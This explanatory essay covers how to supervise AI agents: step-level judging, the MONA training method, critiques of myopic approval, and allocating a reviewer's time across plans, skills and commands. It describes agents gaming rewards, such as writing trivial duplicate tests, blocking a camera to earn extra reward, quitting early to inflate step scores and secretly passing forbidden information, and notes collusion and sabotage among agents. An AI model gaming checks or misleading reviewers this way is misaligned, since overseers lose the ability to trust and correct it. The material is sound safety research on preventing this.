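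Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested the judging of individual steps directly in *AgentProcessBench*. People with computer science degrees labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs as helpful, neutral or harmful. Once an agent made a mistake, later steps that depended on it also counted as harmful until the agent corrected it. Two annotators labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps.

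Twenty language models then labelled the same steps. The best, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps and correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, in 65.8% of runs. Newer models would probably do better. The two models that Fan and colleagues examined most closely tended to call steps helpful when they weren't, and had particular trouble with neutral ones. Training an agent on labels with that bias would reward some mistakes.

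Step scores can mislead even when each label is correct. One of the weaker agents had a surprisingly high share of helpful steps because it stopped early on hard tasks, before it could make more mistakes. Training an agent to maximize that share could teach it to give up early.

Combining step scores with predictions of the final result often worked better than using either alone. When one model chose among eight attempts at difficult research questions, it picked a correct one 56.6% of the time by predicting the final result, and 64.2% when it also used its step scores. All five judges that Fan and colleagues tested did better with the combination than with predictions of the final result alone, although one did better still when choosing by the share of helpful steps.

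The human annotators also needed help, because in pilot studies they found the steps of complex tasks ambiguous and agreed less often. Fan and colleagues therefore gave them official solutions and labels suggested by three models. To check whether the suggested labels had biased the results, they had other annotators label 100 runs without seeing them, and 84% of the new labels matched the originals. That is reassuring about the models' influence, but it doesn't show how well people judge steps without an official solution, which someone supervising a new database move wouldn't have.

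## Rewarding steps the overseer can judge in advance

An agent can learn to cheat even if reviewers score every step carefully. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for later rewards as well as its own score, so an agent can benefit from an early step that makes high scores easier to get later. Suppose the agent in the database move writes a check that compares the old tables with the new ones, then loads the tables. A reviewer scores the check, and software scores the load by running the check. A check that compares only row counts contains no errors, but even a careless load will pass it.

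*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, divides reward hacking into two kinds. In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when the agent pads a broken copy with empty rows in a single command. In *multi-step reward hacking*, an undesired strategy earns a high total reward that requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. The weak check and the careless load are an example, because the same load would fail a thorough check.

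Multi-step hacks are harder to catch because there are far more possible sequences than single actions, and early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones or lead to situations no person has seen before. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a training method that removes the incentive for multi-step hacks without anyone having to detect them. It does not address single-step hacks, which Farquhar and colleagues consider easier to detect and prevent.

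### The two objectives

At step i, ordinary training pushes the agent towards the action a that maximizes

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ γ·r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²·r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … ]

The first term is the reward for the current step. The expectation, E, covers every later reward until the job ends, each discounted for delay. MONA drops the expectation and maximizes

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the job. The optimization is myopic because later rewards don't count, but the overseer looks ahead when giving approval. Without that approval, the agent would have no reason to back up a table, since a backup brings no immediate reward.

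Suppose a weak check scores 0.8 and the load that follows scores 1.0, while a thorough check scores 0.9 and the load that follows scores only 0.6. Without discounting, ordinary training credits the weak check with 1.8 and the thorough one with 1.5. MONA credits them with 0.8 and 0.9, so the agent learns to write the thorough check. The reviewer has to rate the weak check slightly lower, but doesn't have to realise that it prepares a cheat. If both checks scored 0.9, MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer either.

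Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using a diagram with an arrow from each action to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action. Under ordinary training, such a path runs from writing the check, through the later state of the servers, to the score for the load. Under MONA, the load's score doesn't count when the agent writes the check, so the agent has no incentive to control it. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by misleading the reviewer about the current step. And if the check turns out weak for some other reason, the agent can still exploit it when it loads the tables.

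### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In the paper's test-writing experiment, the agent, a language model called Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. A fixed model scored each test for validity and correctness but ignored whether the tests covered the problem. The agent then wrote a program, which earned a score for the share of those tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. Ordinary training and MONA used the same scores and differed only in whether the program's score also counted as credit for the tests.

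After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same correct test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Over ten training runs per method, ordinary training produced more of the measured reward but worse results on good tests that the researchers had held back, so a developer who looked only at the measured reward would have chosen the wrong agent.

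The transcripts contain an earlier hint at 300 to 400 training steps, when both agents were writing reasonable programs. On a problem about capitalizing words, the ordinary agent's tests never used more than one word, while the MONA agent's included whole sentences. A reviewer scoring the single-word tests individually would have found little to object to.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the task to make cheating likely. They told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve, and the length penalty made returning the list more attractive than sorting it. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that the agent sometimes used a single-step hack, writing a program with a special case for each test. The length penalty helped MONA by discouraging this hack, because such programs are long. The researchers also tried an auction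 between two agents, but ordinary training never settled on the collusion they expected, so MONA had no collusion to prevent.

In another of their experiments, which has longer sequences of steps, an agent moves around a four-by-four grid containing two boxes, a hole and a camera. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want it to push in just one box, and the run ends when the camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. If the intended route takes 6 moves and the cheat takes 20, the agent earns 0.94 for the intended route and 1.80 for the cheat. Blocking the camera earns nothing in itself, so training favors it only if later rewards count.

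*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) summarizes the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for agents controlled by neural networks. With ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath confirmed these figures from the released data but did not repeat the training at full length, so this is not an independent replication.

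Farquhar and colleagues also used MONA to train an agent that initially always blocked the camera, and the agent stopped doing so. MONA therefore doesn't work only by keeping an agent from ever trying the cheat. However, they calculated the approval from a policy that already solved the task as intended, which someone overseeing a new job wouldn't have.

### A dial between MONA and ordinary training

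The *optimization horizon* is the number of steps whose rewards influence the training of the current step. It is 1 under MONA and the length of the whole job under ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues also describe settings in between, which they call M-step myopia. If we number the steps from the current one, and count so that M = 1 gives MONA, the agent maximizes

E[ rᴵ(1) + γ·rᴵ(2) + … + γᴹ⁻¹·rᴵ(M) + rᴬ(M) ]

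Training counts the agent's rewards for M steps and relies on the overseer's approval for everything after that. This differs from using a low discount factor, which shrinks later rewards without removing them. With γ at 0.9, a reward 20 steps away still counts for 12% of its value, so a large enough reward could make a long cheating plan worthwhile. With M at 5, that reward has no direct influence on training.

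A later reward can still influence the agent's current choice indirectly. When M is 2, that choice depends on the next reward, which depends on the agent's next action. Training has shaped that action to suit the reward after it. Farquhar and colleagues expect this chain of influence to be less dangerous than optimizing for the whole job, but say its effects are hard to predict.

In the grid, a longer horizon made cheating more likely, but the agent needed one to complete the task reliably when the researchers added random noise to the approval. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without cheating. But the researchers could identify that horizon because they knew what cheating looked like in the grid. A company that suspects its agent of hacks it can't recognise can't choose a horizon this way.

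A longer horizon doesn't always increase reward or risk. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that considers one step earns 91 and an agent that considers two earns −91, because the better path happens to look good at first and the worse one looks good slightly later. Similarly, an agent with a short horizon could prepare for a long hack without planning to, because the preparation itself scores well, and then need only a few steps to exploit it. MONA therefore removes an incentive for multi-step hacks but does not guarantee that they never occur.

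### Approval that depends on outcomes

Seeing how things turn out before giving approval, much as Gao and colleagues did when scoring groups of actions, can improve the approval but can also reward cheating. If a reviewer approves the weak check because the later load passed, the load's score becomes part of rᴬ, and the agent earns credit for preparing the cheat even though its optimization horizon is 1. In an experiment on loan applications, MONA stopped an agent from secretly passing on forbidden information, but the behaviour returned when approval depended on how a fixed model completed the job.

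Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of forming approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies them to the agent's proposal for a check in the database move.

| How the overseer decides | In the database move | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the job | The reviewer asks whether they would use this check themselves | Rules out plans the reviewer couldn't complete |
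| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The reviewer asks whether the check will help the agent do the job well | The reviewer may misjudge it |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | Traders predict that the load will score well | Traders may foresee the cheat without mentioning it |
| Finishes the job in a simulator or for real | The reviewer loads the tables and runs the check | The agent can steer the reviewer into completing the cheat |
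| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | The agent loads the tables carelessly and passes | Removes only cheats that depend on something the simulator lacks |
| Lets the agent finish for real and uses its final reward | The same happens on the company's servers | Gives the same incentives as ordinary training |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and used it in their main experiments. An overseer could still put a lot of effort into a proposed step before judging it, by researching it for weeks during training or asking the agent to explain it, although an explanation also gives the agent a chance to mislead.

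Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, makes one exception for agents that use computers. In the discussion below the blog post, he recommends letting the overseer see an action's immediate result, such as the page that opens after a click. In the database move, the reviewer would see the message a command printed but not whether the whole job succeeded. This should prevent some silly mistakes at little risk, as long as a single action can't mislead the reviewer much.

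### How large a step should be

MONA protects only against hacks that span more than one step, so a larger step leaves more room for cheating inside it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately. The step should also be safely smaller than one in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. Steps could be quite long for a weak agent, but nobody knows how short they would have to be for a system far more capable than people.

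Natural steps include one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. For an agent that operates a computer by clicking, Shah suggests larger steps of perhaps 100 small actions each. The 240 commands of the database move would then make three steps. A reviewer could probably judge 100 routine clicks for booking a restaurant more easily than 100 commands on a live server.

A step with a short description can also be hard to judge. A five-line plan takes less than a minute to read, but He and colleagues found that people easily miss flaws in plans. The company would need to measure how accurately its reviewers judge steps of different sizes, for instance by including some with known faults.

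The limit on harm creates a different problem, because a single command can wipe a server, and dividing the job further can't make that step small enough. During training, the company can use disposable servers, where a mistaken wipe does no harm. For real work, it could replace the command with one that disconnects the old server and keeps its disks for a month. The agent could still make a mistake in one step, but people would have time to undo it.

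### When the agent draws the boundary

Farquhar and colleagues decided what counted as a step in their experiments, but an agent that writes its own skills can change what a step contains. Each call to the backup skill, for example, runs six commands. If training treats each call as one step, MONA removes the incentive to prepare a hack in one call and exploit it in another, but not the incentive to do both within the same call.

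Suppose the agent, like the robot in Konidaris's example, merges its skills until only one remains, "move a database". One step then contains all 240 commands and ends with the final reward. MONA is then equivalent to ordinary training on the result of the job, even though its optimization horizon is still 1.

The agent may even have an incentive to merge steps into one skill. In the earlier example, the weak check earns 0.8 under MONA because the load's score of 1.0 counts toward the next step. If the agent puts the check and the load into one skill, and training adds up the rewards earned inside it, both scores count together. The weak check and careless load then earn 1.8, while the honest combination earns 1.5.

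Boundaries that a network learns aren't a dependable alternative, because training can leave the overseer with no fixed unit to judge. Harb and colleagues found that training can shrink an option to a single action, and Kobayashi and colleagues found that it can stretch one internal code over a whole task.

Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response it could take into account. This definition helps count the steps in skills written as code. A skill that reads the size of a table and then chooses what to do contains more than one step, even if the language model made only one call, because the skill has responded to its environment.

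Someone other than the agent should therefore set the boundaries between steps. Software could end a step after a fixed number of commands, and before any command that deletes data or changes a check used for scoring. Writing or merging a skill should be a separate step that needs its own approval. Each later call to the unchanged skill could then count as one step, as long as the overseer can still judge its effects. If a skill is stored as a vector of numbers, the overseer has no code to read, so ending a step at each command is safer.

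### Good strategies that people can't foresee

MONA also prevents an agent from learning some good strategies. In 2016, AlphaGo's Move 37 looked like a blunder to top Go players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve moves in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, for an agent to learn with MONA.

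Go has a perfectly specified reward. When an agent earns a high score in a task with an imperfect reward, and nobody understands how, people may be unable to tell whether it found a brilliant strategy or a flaw in the scoring. MONA can also appear to reduce performance when it doesn't. In the test-writing experiment, the MONA agent earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

MONA allows an agent to do better than its overseer. Suppose the approval, rᴬ, equals the value that an expert's policy would obtain from the next state. Maximizing rᴵ + rᴬ then means choosing the best action now, assuming the expert takes over afterwards. Doing this at every step is at least as good as following the expert throughout, for much the same reason that Sutton and colleagues' rule for interrupting options never lowers value. But the theorem assumes that the approval is exactly right, and the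 comparison is in terms of rᴵ, which may be the imperfect reward that caused the problem.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of 2025, when they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, except where even rare disguised failures would be intolerable and the developers didn't trust their monitoring. They also hadn't compared MONA with ordinary training on tasks where cheating wasn't the expected result, and Shah said the core team had moved on to other work, so we mostly don't know how much MONA reduces performance on such tasks.

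### Wrongly learned goals and missing context

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, examined the same idea in a 2023 essay, before it was called MONA. He later retitled the essay *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. He got the idea from Holden Karnofsky, who credited it mainly to Paul Christiano. In this version, the agent thinks in isolation and proposes a step, and people score some of the proposals before anyone carries them out. Each score changes only what the agent learned from its thinking since the previous step.

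Byrnes agrees that step approval solves one problem with ordinary training, which can reinforce small, unnoticed acts of manipulation or power-seeking until the agent becomes good at them. But he thinks a harder problem remains. To predict what reviewers will approve, an agent has to form expectations about what will happen later. Those expectations usually correlate with approval, so training may produce an agent that cares about later outcomes for their own sake. Training wouldn't correct this as long as caring about them helped the agent score well. The mismatch between what the agent cares about and what reviewers approve would appear only in an unfamiliar situation, perhaps too late to correct.

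In his view, long periods of unsupervised thinking make this worse because training then rewards the agent for inventing subgoals and strategies and for working out how reviewers think. An agent that came to value matching row counts might pass every review until it could alter the counts without being seen.

Karnofsky replies, in a passage Byrnes quotes, that such failures seem noticeably less likely under step approval than failures from reinforcing unintended outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem. They accept that an agent might reason about its own goals and take a single action that commits it to a longer plan, although MONA's training gives it no incentive to do so. Their language-model tasks had two steps each, too few to show whether long-term goals would form.

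Byrnes's stronger objection is about capability. He asks readers to imagine an employee who believes that the world will end whenever they press "send", and who cares only about how the email will look to their boss. This employee has no reason to advance the project, so the boss must recognise the one useful proposal among many that look similar. In his example, an agent designing an airplane proposes asking a bolt supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel. Only someone who knows the project in detail can tell whether the question matters.

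In the database move, a reviewer of command 131, which deletes a temporary file, would lack context in the same way. Byrnes adds that agents would be bad at gathering information. If an agent asks to buy a copy of a safety standard because it is uncertain about a rule, the reviewer can't check whether it is uncertain. So the agent would learn to ask questions that look useful to reviewers, whether or not it needs the answers.

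He suspects that highly capable systems trained this way might achieve nothing significant, but he bases this on a particular kind of future AI and says it may not apply to language models. Shah's account of an agent booking a restaurant is more optimistic. The overseer might approve a wrong click, but would then see the history and the new page, and could approve going back. The resulting agent might be inefficient but still useful. Another participant in that discussion suggested having AI debaters point out flaws in a proposed step until a human rater could decide. That would help give the rater context, provided the debaters couldn't also mislead the rater.

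Heath's extension of the grid experiment gives a first indication of how imperfect approval affects an agent's behaviour. Heath replaced the perfect approval with the difference between two simple classifiers' estimates, the chance of the intended behaviour minus the chance of cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval.

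The result provides little evidence about how well learned approval could eventually work. That run had 1,536 training steps, while the original agents had about a million, and Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The classifiers also learned from examples marked as cheating, which requires someone to recognise the cheat, whereas MONA is supposed to work even when nobody can.

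### Whether a short horizon helps at all

In 2020, Richard Ngo, also an AI safety researcher, questioned whether myopic training has any real advantage. For every approval function M(s, a), he pointed out, there is an ordinary reward function that makes the same behaviour optimal:

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ · maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state. Under ordinary training, the value of an action is its reward plus γ times the value of the best next action. If M gives the values, ordinary training adds back the term that R subtracts, so the total is M again. A short horizon therefore doesn't by itself rule out any behaviour.

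Ngo also argued that to train a competitive agent, overseers would have to approve actions based on the results they predict. If overseers think getting access to more servers will help the agent finish its task, they will approve that step, much as a reward for finishing would encourage it. An agent trained on approval may also think far ahead, because it has to predict what a far-sighted overseer will like.

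Shah accepted the equivalence and agreed that short-sighted training needn't produce short-sighted thinking. He defended approval on the grounds that people make different mistakes when giving it than when specifying rewards. A small error in a reward can make a disastrous plan score highest, because the agent searches for any route to a high total. Similar errors in approval are less likely to do this, because people would have to approve the plan's steps. Ngo replied that if the agent had misled its overseer about where the steps were leading, that one mistake could affect the approval of every step.

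The equivalence is weaker in practice because a designer needs M to write down R, and so has to do all the work of judging actions anyway. The rewards people usually write, such as one point for each table with a matching row count, are much simpler. The test-writing experiment also shows a benefit from the shorter horizon alone, since both methods used the same scores. Judging whether the agent should have access to another server requires forecasting how a long job will go, but judging whether a test is correct doesn't, so the experiment doesn't settle Ngo's point about prediction.

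## Choosing a level and combining several

However the agent was trained, the company still has to decide what to check when the agent works on real servers. If one administrator has thirty minutes to review the whole database move, that allows 7.5 seconds for each of the 240 commands, or 6 minutes for each of the five subgoals in the plan.

### A model of the reviewer's time

Different levels of review reveal different faults. The agent might put the wipe fourth in its plan, before it points the applications at the new server, which would cut customers off and destroy any orders placed since the data was copied. The backup skill might report success even though two large tables have no backup. Or the agent might name the wrong server in the wipe command.

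| Fault | Plan | Skill's code | Single commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | Visible in the order of the lines | Not visible | Visible only to a reviewer who remembers that the applications haven't moved yet |
| Faulty backup skill | Hidden behind "back up the tables" | Visible to a reviewer who asks what happens after ten minutes | Each command looks normal |
| Wrong server | The line correctly reads "wipe the old server" | Not visible, because the agent writes this command itself | Visible to a reviewer who knows which server is live |

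For each fault i, let pᵢ be the chance that the job contains it, hᵢ the harm it does if nobody notices, and dᵢ the chance that the administrator notices in time. The average harm that a review prevents is

Σᵢ pᵢ · hᵢ · dᵢ

The administrator controls only dᵢ, by deciding how to spend the thirty minutes.

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The wrong order has a 10% chance of occurring and would cost €100,000, the faulty skill has a 5% chance and would cost €200,000, and the wrong server has a 2% chance and would cost €500,000. Each fault therefore costs an average of €10,000 per job, so the ranking depends only on how well each kind of review detects faults.

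The administrator could spend all 30 minutes on the plan or all 30 on the commands. They could also combine levels by spending 5 minutes on the plan, 15 on the skill's forty lines of code, and 1 on each of the ten commands that delete something.

| | Plan only | Commands only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of noticing the wrong order | 50% | 5% | 40% |
| Chance of noticing the faulty skill | 5% | 5% | 40% |
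| Chance of noticing the wrong server | 0% | 10% | 60% |
| Average harm prevented, out of €30,000 | €5,500 | €2,000 | €14,000 |

The 10% is close to the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands. The 50% is more generous than the results of He and colleagues, whose participants trusted most flawed plans. But a misplaced wipe is easier to see than the flaws in those plans.

The mixture does best because the value of another minute depends on how many the administrator has already spent. An administrator who is going to notice the misplaced wipe will probably do so within five minutes, so the other twenty-five add little. The first few seconds spent checking a command also add little, because nobody can look up which server is live in 7.5 seconds, though a minute is enough.

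### What would reverse the ranking

Let a, b and c be the average harm per job from the wrong order, the faulty skill and the wrong server. With the detection chances in the table, reading commands beats reading the plan when

0.05a + 0.05b + 0.10c > 0.50a + 0.05b, or c > 4.5a

If the servers had confusingly similar names and the chance of a mix-up were 10% instead of 2%, c would be €50,000 and reading commands would be the better choice. It would also be better if the administrator noticed the wrong server more than 45% of the time. People guarding their own database might notice that often on a short job.

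Software changes the comparison more. Auto mode blocked 89% of plainly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. If it blocked the mistaken wipe at that rate, it would prevent €8,900 of harm from the wrong server alone and leave the administrator's thirty minutes free for the plan and the skill. But the company did ask for a wipe and only the target is wrong, and on requests of that kind a later version of Claude Code's check blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions. That rate would prevent €4,600 of harm.

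Reading only the plan beats the mixture if the other two faults hardly matter. If b and c are equal, a has to be more than 9.5 times as large as either. A company could reach that ratio by testing the backup skill on large tables and denying the agent permission to delete anything on the new server.

The model leaves out the harm done by false alarms and any fault that nobody thought to list. It also doesn't cover two checks that could catch the same fault. Multiplying their miss rates gives the chance that both miss it only if the checks fail independently, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that they may not. The testers blocked 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, so with independent failures they should have blocked about 16 of the 116 that auto mode missed, but they blocked only 6. Commands that got past the software were apparently harder for people to catch too. A reviewer who reads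 the plan has different blind spots from software that reads commands, so adding a check at another level will probably help more than adding a second one at the same level.

### Rules for choosing what a person sees

The mixture relied on a rule to pick ten commands out of 240. Companies already use such rules. Before Anthropic released auto mode, an engineer at Nuro built a substitute that sent every pending action to a small model. According to Vorwerck, it automatically approved the 90% of actions that were routine and passed anything sensitive to a person. In the database move, that would leave a person 24 commands to review, with 75 seconds for each.

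The most natural rule is to pick actions that are irreversible or could do great harm. But the text of a command, such as the deletion in command 131, often doesn't show whether anyone can undo it. The rule can also miss harm that builds up over several steps.

But an irreversible step is a good moment to check more than the step itself. Just before the wipe, the administrator could compare all 24 tables on the two servers, confirm that the applications are using the new one, and read the server's name in the command. These checks would reveal all three faults before any did lasting damage. Thirty minutes spent on them might well prevent more harm than the mixture, although fixing a fault so late means redoing work. The database move has only one such step, whereas an agent that emails 5,000 customers does something irreversible with every message.

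Another rule sends new skills to a person and lets familiar ones run. The backup skill is familiar and has a clean record, but that record comes from jobs with small tables, and two of today's tables are larger. The software that applies the rule should therefore check the situation as well as the skill, and ask for a review when, say, a table is larger than any the skill has copied. Someone has to choose which features of the situation count. With enough of them, every situation is new and the administrator is back to reading everything. The rule also doesn't cover the 96 commands that the agent writes without using a skill.

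A third possibility is to let the agent ask when it is unsure. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic regards training models to recognise their own uncertainty as an important safeguard alongside permission systems and human approval. How sure an agent needs to be depends on the stakes. Let q be the probability that an action is right, H the harm if it is wrong, and c the cost of interrupting someone. Asking is worthwhile when

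(1 − q) · H > c

If an interruption costs €10 and deleting the wrong scratch file costs €100, the agent should ask when it is less than 90% sure. If wiping the wrong server costs €500,000, it should ask when it is less than 99.998% sure. Nobody has good reason to trust a model's confidence to that precision, and an agent that has mixed up the servers' names will probably report high confidence. The company should therefore require approval for the wipe however confident the agent is.

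Agents are also poor at conveying how urgent a question is. An Anthropic engineer quoted in Hochstein (2026), *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, compares them to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. If every request sounds like an emergency, people have to read each one to find out which ones matter, and the rule saves them little time.

All these rules require someone to know in advance what looks suspicious. Random sampling doesn't, but it is a weak defence against a single disastrous command. If the administrator picks 12 of the 240 commands at random and spends two and a half minutes on each, the administrator has a 5% chance of picking the wipe.

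Sampling works better against faults that recur. Suppose the company fully audits a random 5% of its jobs, and a skill fails on every job. After 59 jobs, there is a 95% chance that at least one audit has covered a failure. The audit has to check single actions and their results, because the plan and the skill's own report both look fine. An auditor could take one table, follow it from the line "back up the tables" through the skill's commands, and try to restore the copy. If the auditor picks four of the 24 tables at random, there is a 31% chance of including at least one of the two without a copy. Auditing the two largest tables would find the fault, but only someone who already suspected a problem with size would choose them.

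Random audits also show how much the other rules miss, and companies could publish these figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report three measures, including how well they oversee their agents' actions.

### Supervisory control and the playbook

Engineers studied this choice long before language models existed. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, worked on *supervisory control*, in which a person sets goals for a computer that runs a process from moment to moment. He divided the supervisor's work into planning, teaching the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the results. In *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970), he accounted for the effort that each look takes. A supervisor should look more often when what they last saw goes out of date quickly or when errors do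 serious damage.

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out a scale of ten levels of automation, from the person doing everything to the computer deciding and acting without consulting anyone. In the 2000 version by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, a computer at level 5 acts if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a set time. The scale describes who decides, but not how much each decision covers. At level 5, a person could be approving a five-line plan or each of 240 commands.

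Parasuraman and colleagues added that one system can have different levels for gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. The agent in the database move could list and measure the tables without asking anyone, but need approval to delete one.

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, let the operator choose the size of the decision as well. They called their approach a *playbook*, after the set plays of a sports team. A coach can call a practised play by name or change what one player does in it. Similarly, the operator and the software share a model of tasks divided into subtasks. The operator can hand over a whole task or specify any detail at any level, and the software plans the rest within those limits. An administrator might leave most of the database move to the agent but require checksums for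 the table of card payments and forbid deletions before Friday.

Miller and Parasuraman described a trade-off in which an operator who delegates more has less work but finds it harder to predict what the software will do.

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple version in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision of multiple robots*. Participants supervised a team of simulated robots playing capture the flag. They could call automated plays, steer robots point by point, or do both. They did best with both options, but reported a slightly higher workload.

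Another experiment compared eight interfaces, which differed in how abstract the operator's orders could be and whether an order went to one robot or several. Flexible interfaces produced better results than restricted ones when operators had four robots, but not when they had eight. A likely reason is that choosing a level also takes attention, and operators with eight robots had none to spare. Giving administrators every level of control may therefore help only when they supervise few agents.

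The participants were also giving orders using plays that people had designed, rather than reviewing subgoals that a machine had invented. An agent that writes its own skills starts without a shared playbook. The company could build one by adding a skill only after a person has approved and named it. The operator would then at least know what each play was supposed to do, though not every way it could fail.

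Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, suggests strategy games as a model for supervising several agents. A player can see where trouble is, zoom in and give a precise order without steering every unit. By contrast, a row of terminal windows doesn't show how far each agent has got or how one agent's decision affects the others. The idea is plausible, but he reports no test of it.

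### When one agent sets subgoals for others

In a team of agents, one agent's subgoal can become another's instructions. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, found that agents without a structure avoided large tasks and chose small, safe changes. It then gave them separate roles, with a planner to set out the approach and an executor to carry it out.

Anthropic has used much larger teams in mathematics. In August 2026, it set Claude agents to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic reports that people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities, while the agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked each other's work on them, and proved them. The agents chose what to attempt next from a shared graph of these statements. The run took eleven days.

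Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second run with 1,000 agents. This time people supplied 60 statements to prove, 59 of them milestones on the way to the theorem, along with 47 lemmas that the earlier run had already proved. They told one agent to divide up the work and the other 999 to expect assignments from it. The team finished in 28.7 hours, so a person who watched the whole time could have given each agent about 103 seconds of attention.

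Software checked the individual actions instead. A classifier examined every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all the actions offline. People set the top-level goals and did not have to approve how the lead agent divided the work.

That was reasonable because a bad intermediate statement could waste time but couldn't make Lean accept a false proof. The agents also worked in sandboxes without internet access. As long as the final statement correctly expressed the theorem, it didn't matter if nobody had understood the subgoals. A team moving a live database has neither protection. A bad subgoal can destroy data before any final check, and the check may not cover everything the company cares about.

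Suppose a lead agent gives each of the 24 tables to a different helper, and every helper uses the same backup skill. The lead receives 24 success messages, but they all depend on the same faulty code, so they aren't 24 independent pieces of evidence. A reviewer would learn more from one independent attempt to restore a large table.

A helper given the instruction "clear the old server" also can't tell whether a person approved it or the lead agent made it up. The check on a helper's commands should therefore compare them with the person's request. Otherwise the lead can widen the helpers' permissions by rewording the task.

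Some faults arise only between agents. One helper might free up disk space by deleting files that another has just loaded, even though each is following a sensible instruction. Anthropic found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in its experiments with groups of Claude agents, and its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that quirks harmless in one agent might add up to serious problems in a group. A reviewer who reads one agent's record at a time would miss such problems. They would do better to check a shared list of who is working on what, like the database that the 1,000 agents used to claim tasks and log finished work.

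*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studied teams in which each agent worked for a different user. In all four simulated environments, the team did worse than a single agent serving everyone. When the agents shared a budget, it helped to name a leader and state priorities clearly. For group food orders, a rule about a single action, that no agent could place the order until it had read its messages, rescued more failed orders than running them again. The company could likewise block the wipe until every helper has confirmed that it no longer needs the old server.

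Adding checks everywhere can stall the work. Adomaitis describes a team of agents that spent two weeks building a software product. When the system had to validate every intermediate result perfectly before moving on, the agents got stuck in loops. They made progress once they could leave flaws to fix later. This is one anecdote about software that people can repair, so it wouldn't justify wiping data before fixing a flaw in its backup.

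### The growing work of managing agents

Even with software checking the actions, people who run many agents spend more of their effort managing them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's own employees. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, noted that the share of interactive Claude sessions employees devoted to what the report calls "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the report, dates the rise to a period of about six months, between autumn 2025 and spring 2026.

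Meta-work includes writing specifications for teams of agents, building dashboards and arranging for agents to review one another. The percentages are shares of sessions, not hours, so they don't show that employees spent a fifth of their working time checking agents. They are still some evidence that people are moving from overseeing agents command by command to designing the oversight.

Employees don't have time to read everything their agents write. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long it would take to read a week's output at 250 words a minute. For engineering and research, the estimate was 424 hours, according to Hochstein. Someone who did nothing else for forty hours would get through about 9% of it. Yet agents spent 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person. A company that sees its agents idle has an incentive to cut the administrator's thirty minutes to ten. In the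 model, that would hurt the reading of commands most, since the administrator would have only 2.5 seconds for each command but still two minutes for each subgoal in the plan.

### What Article 14 requires

The law leaves most of this choice open. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require developers to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people responsible must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and override its output or stop it. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

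The category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so moving a customer database wouldn't normally fall under it. For systems in the category, Article 14 doesn't say whether people should approve plans, skills or single actions. It comes closest to specifying what they should approve in the case of remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, two people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

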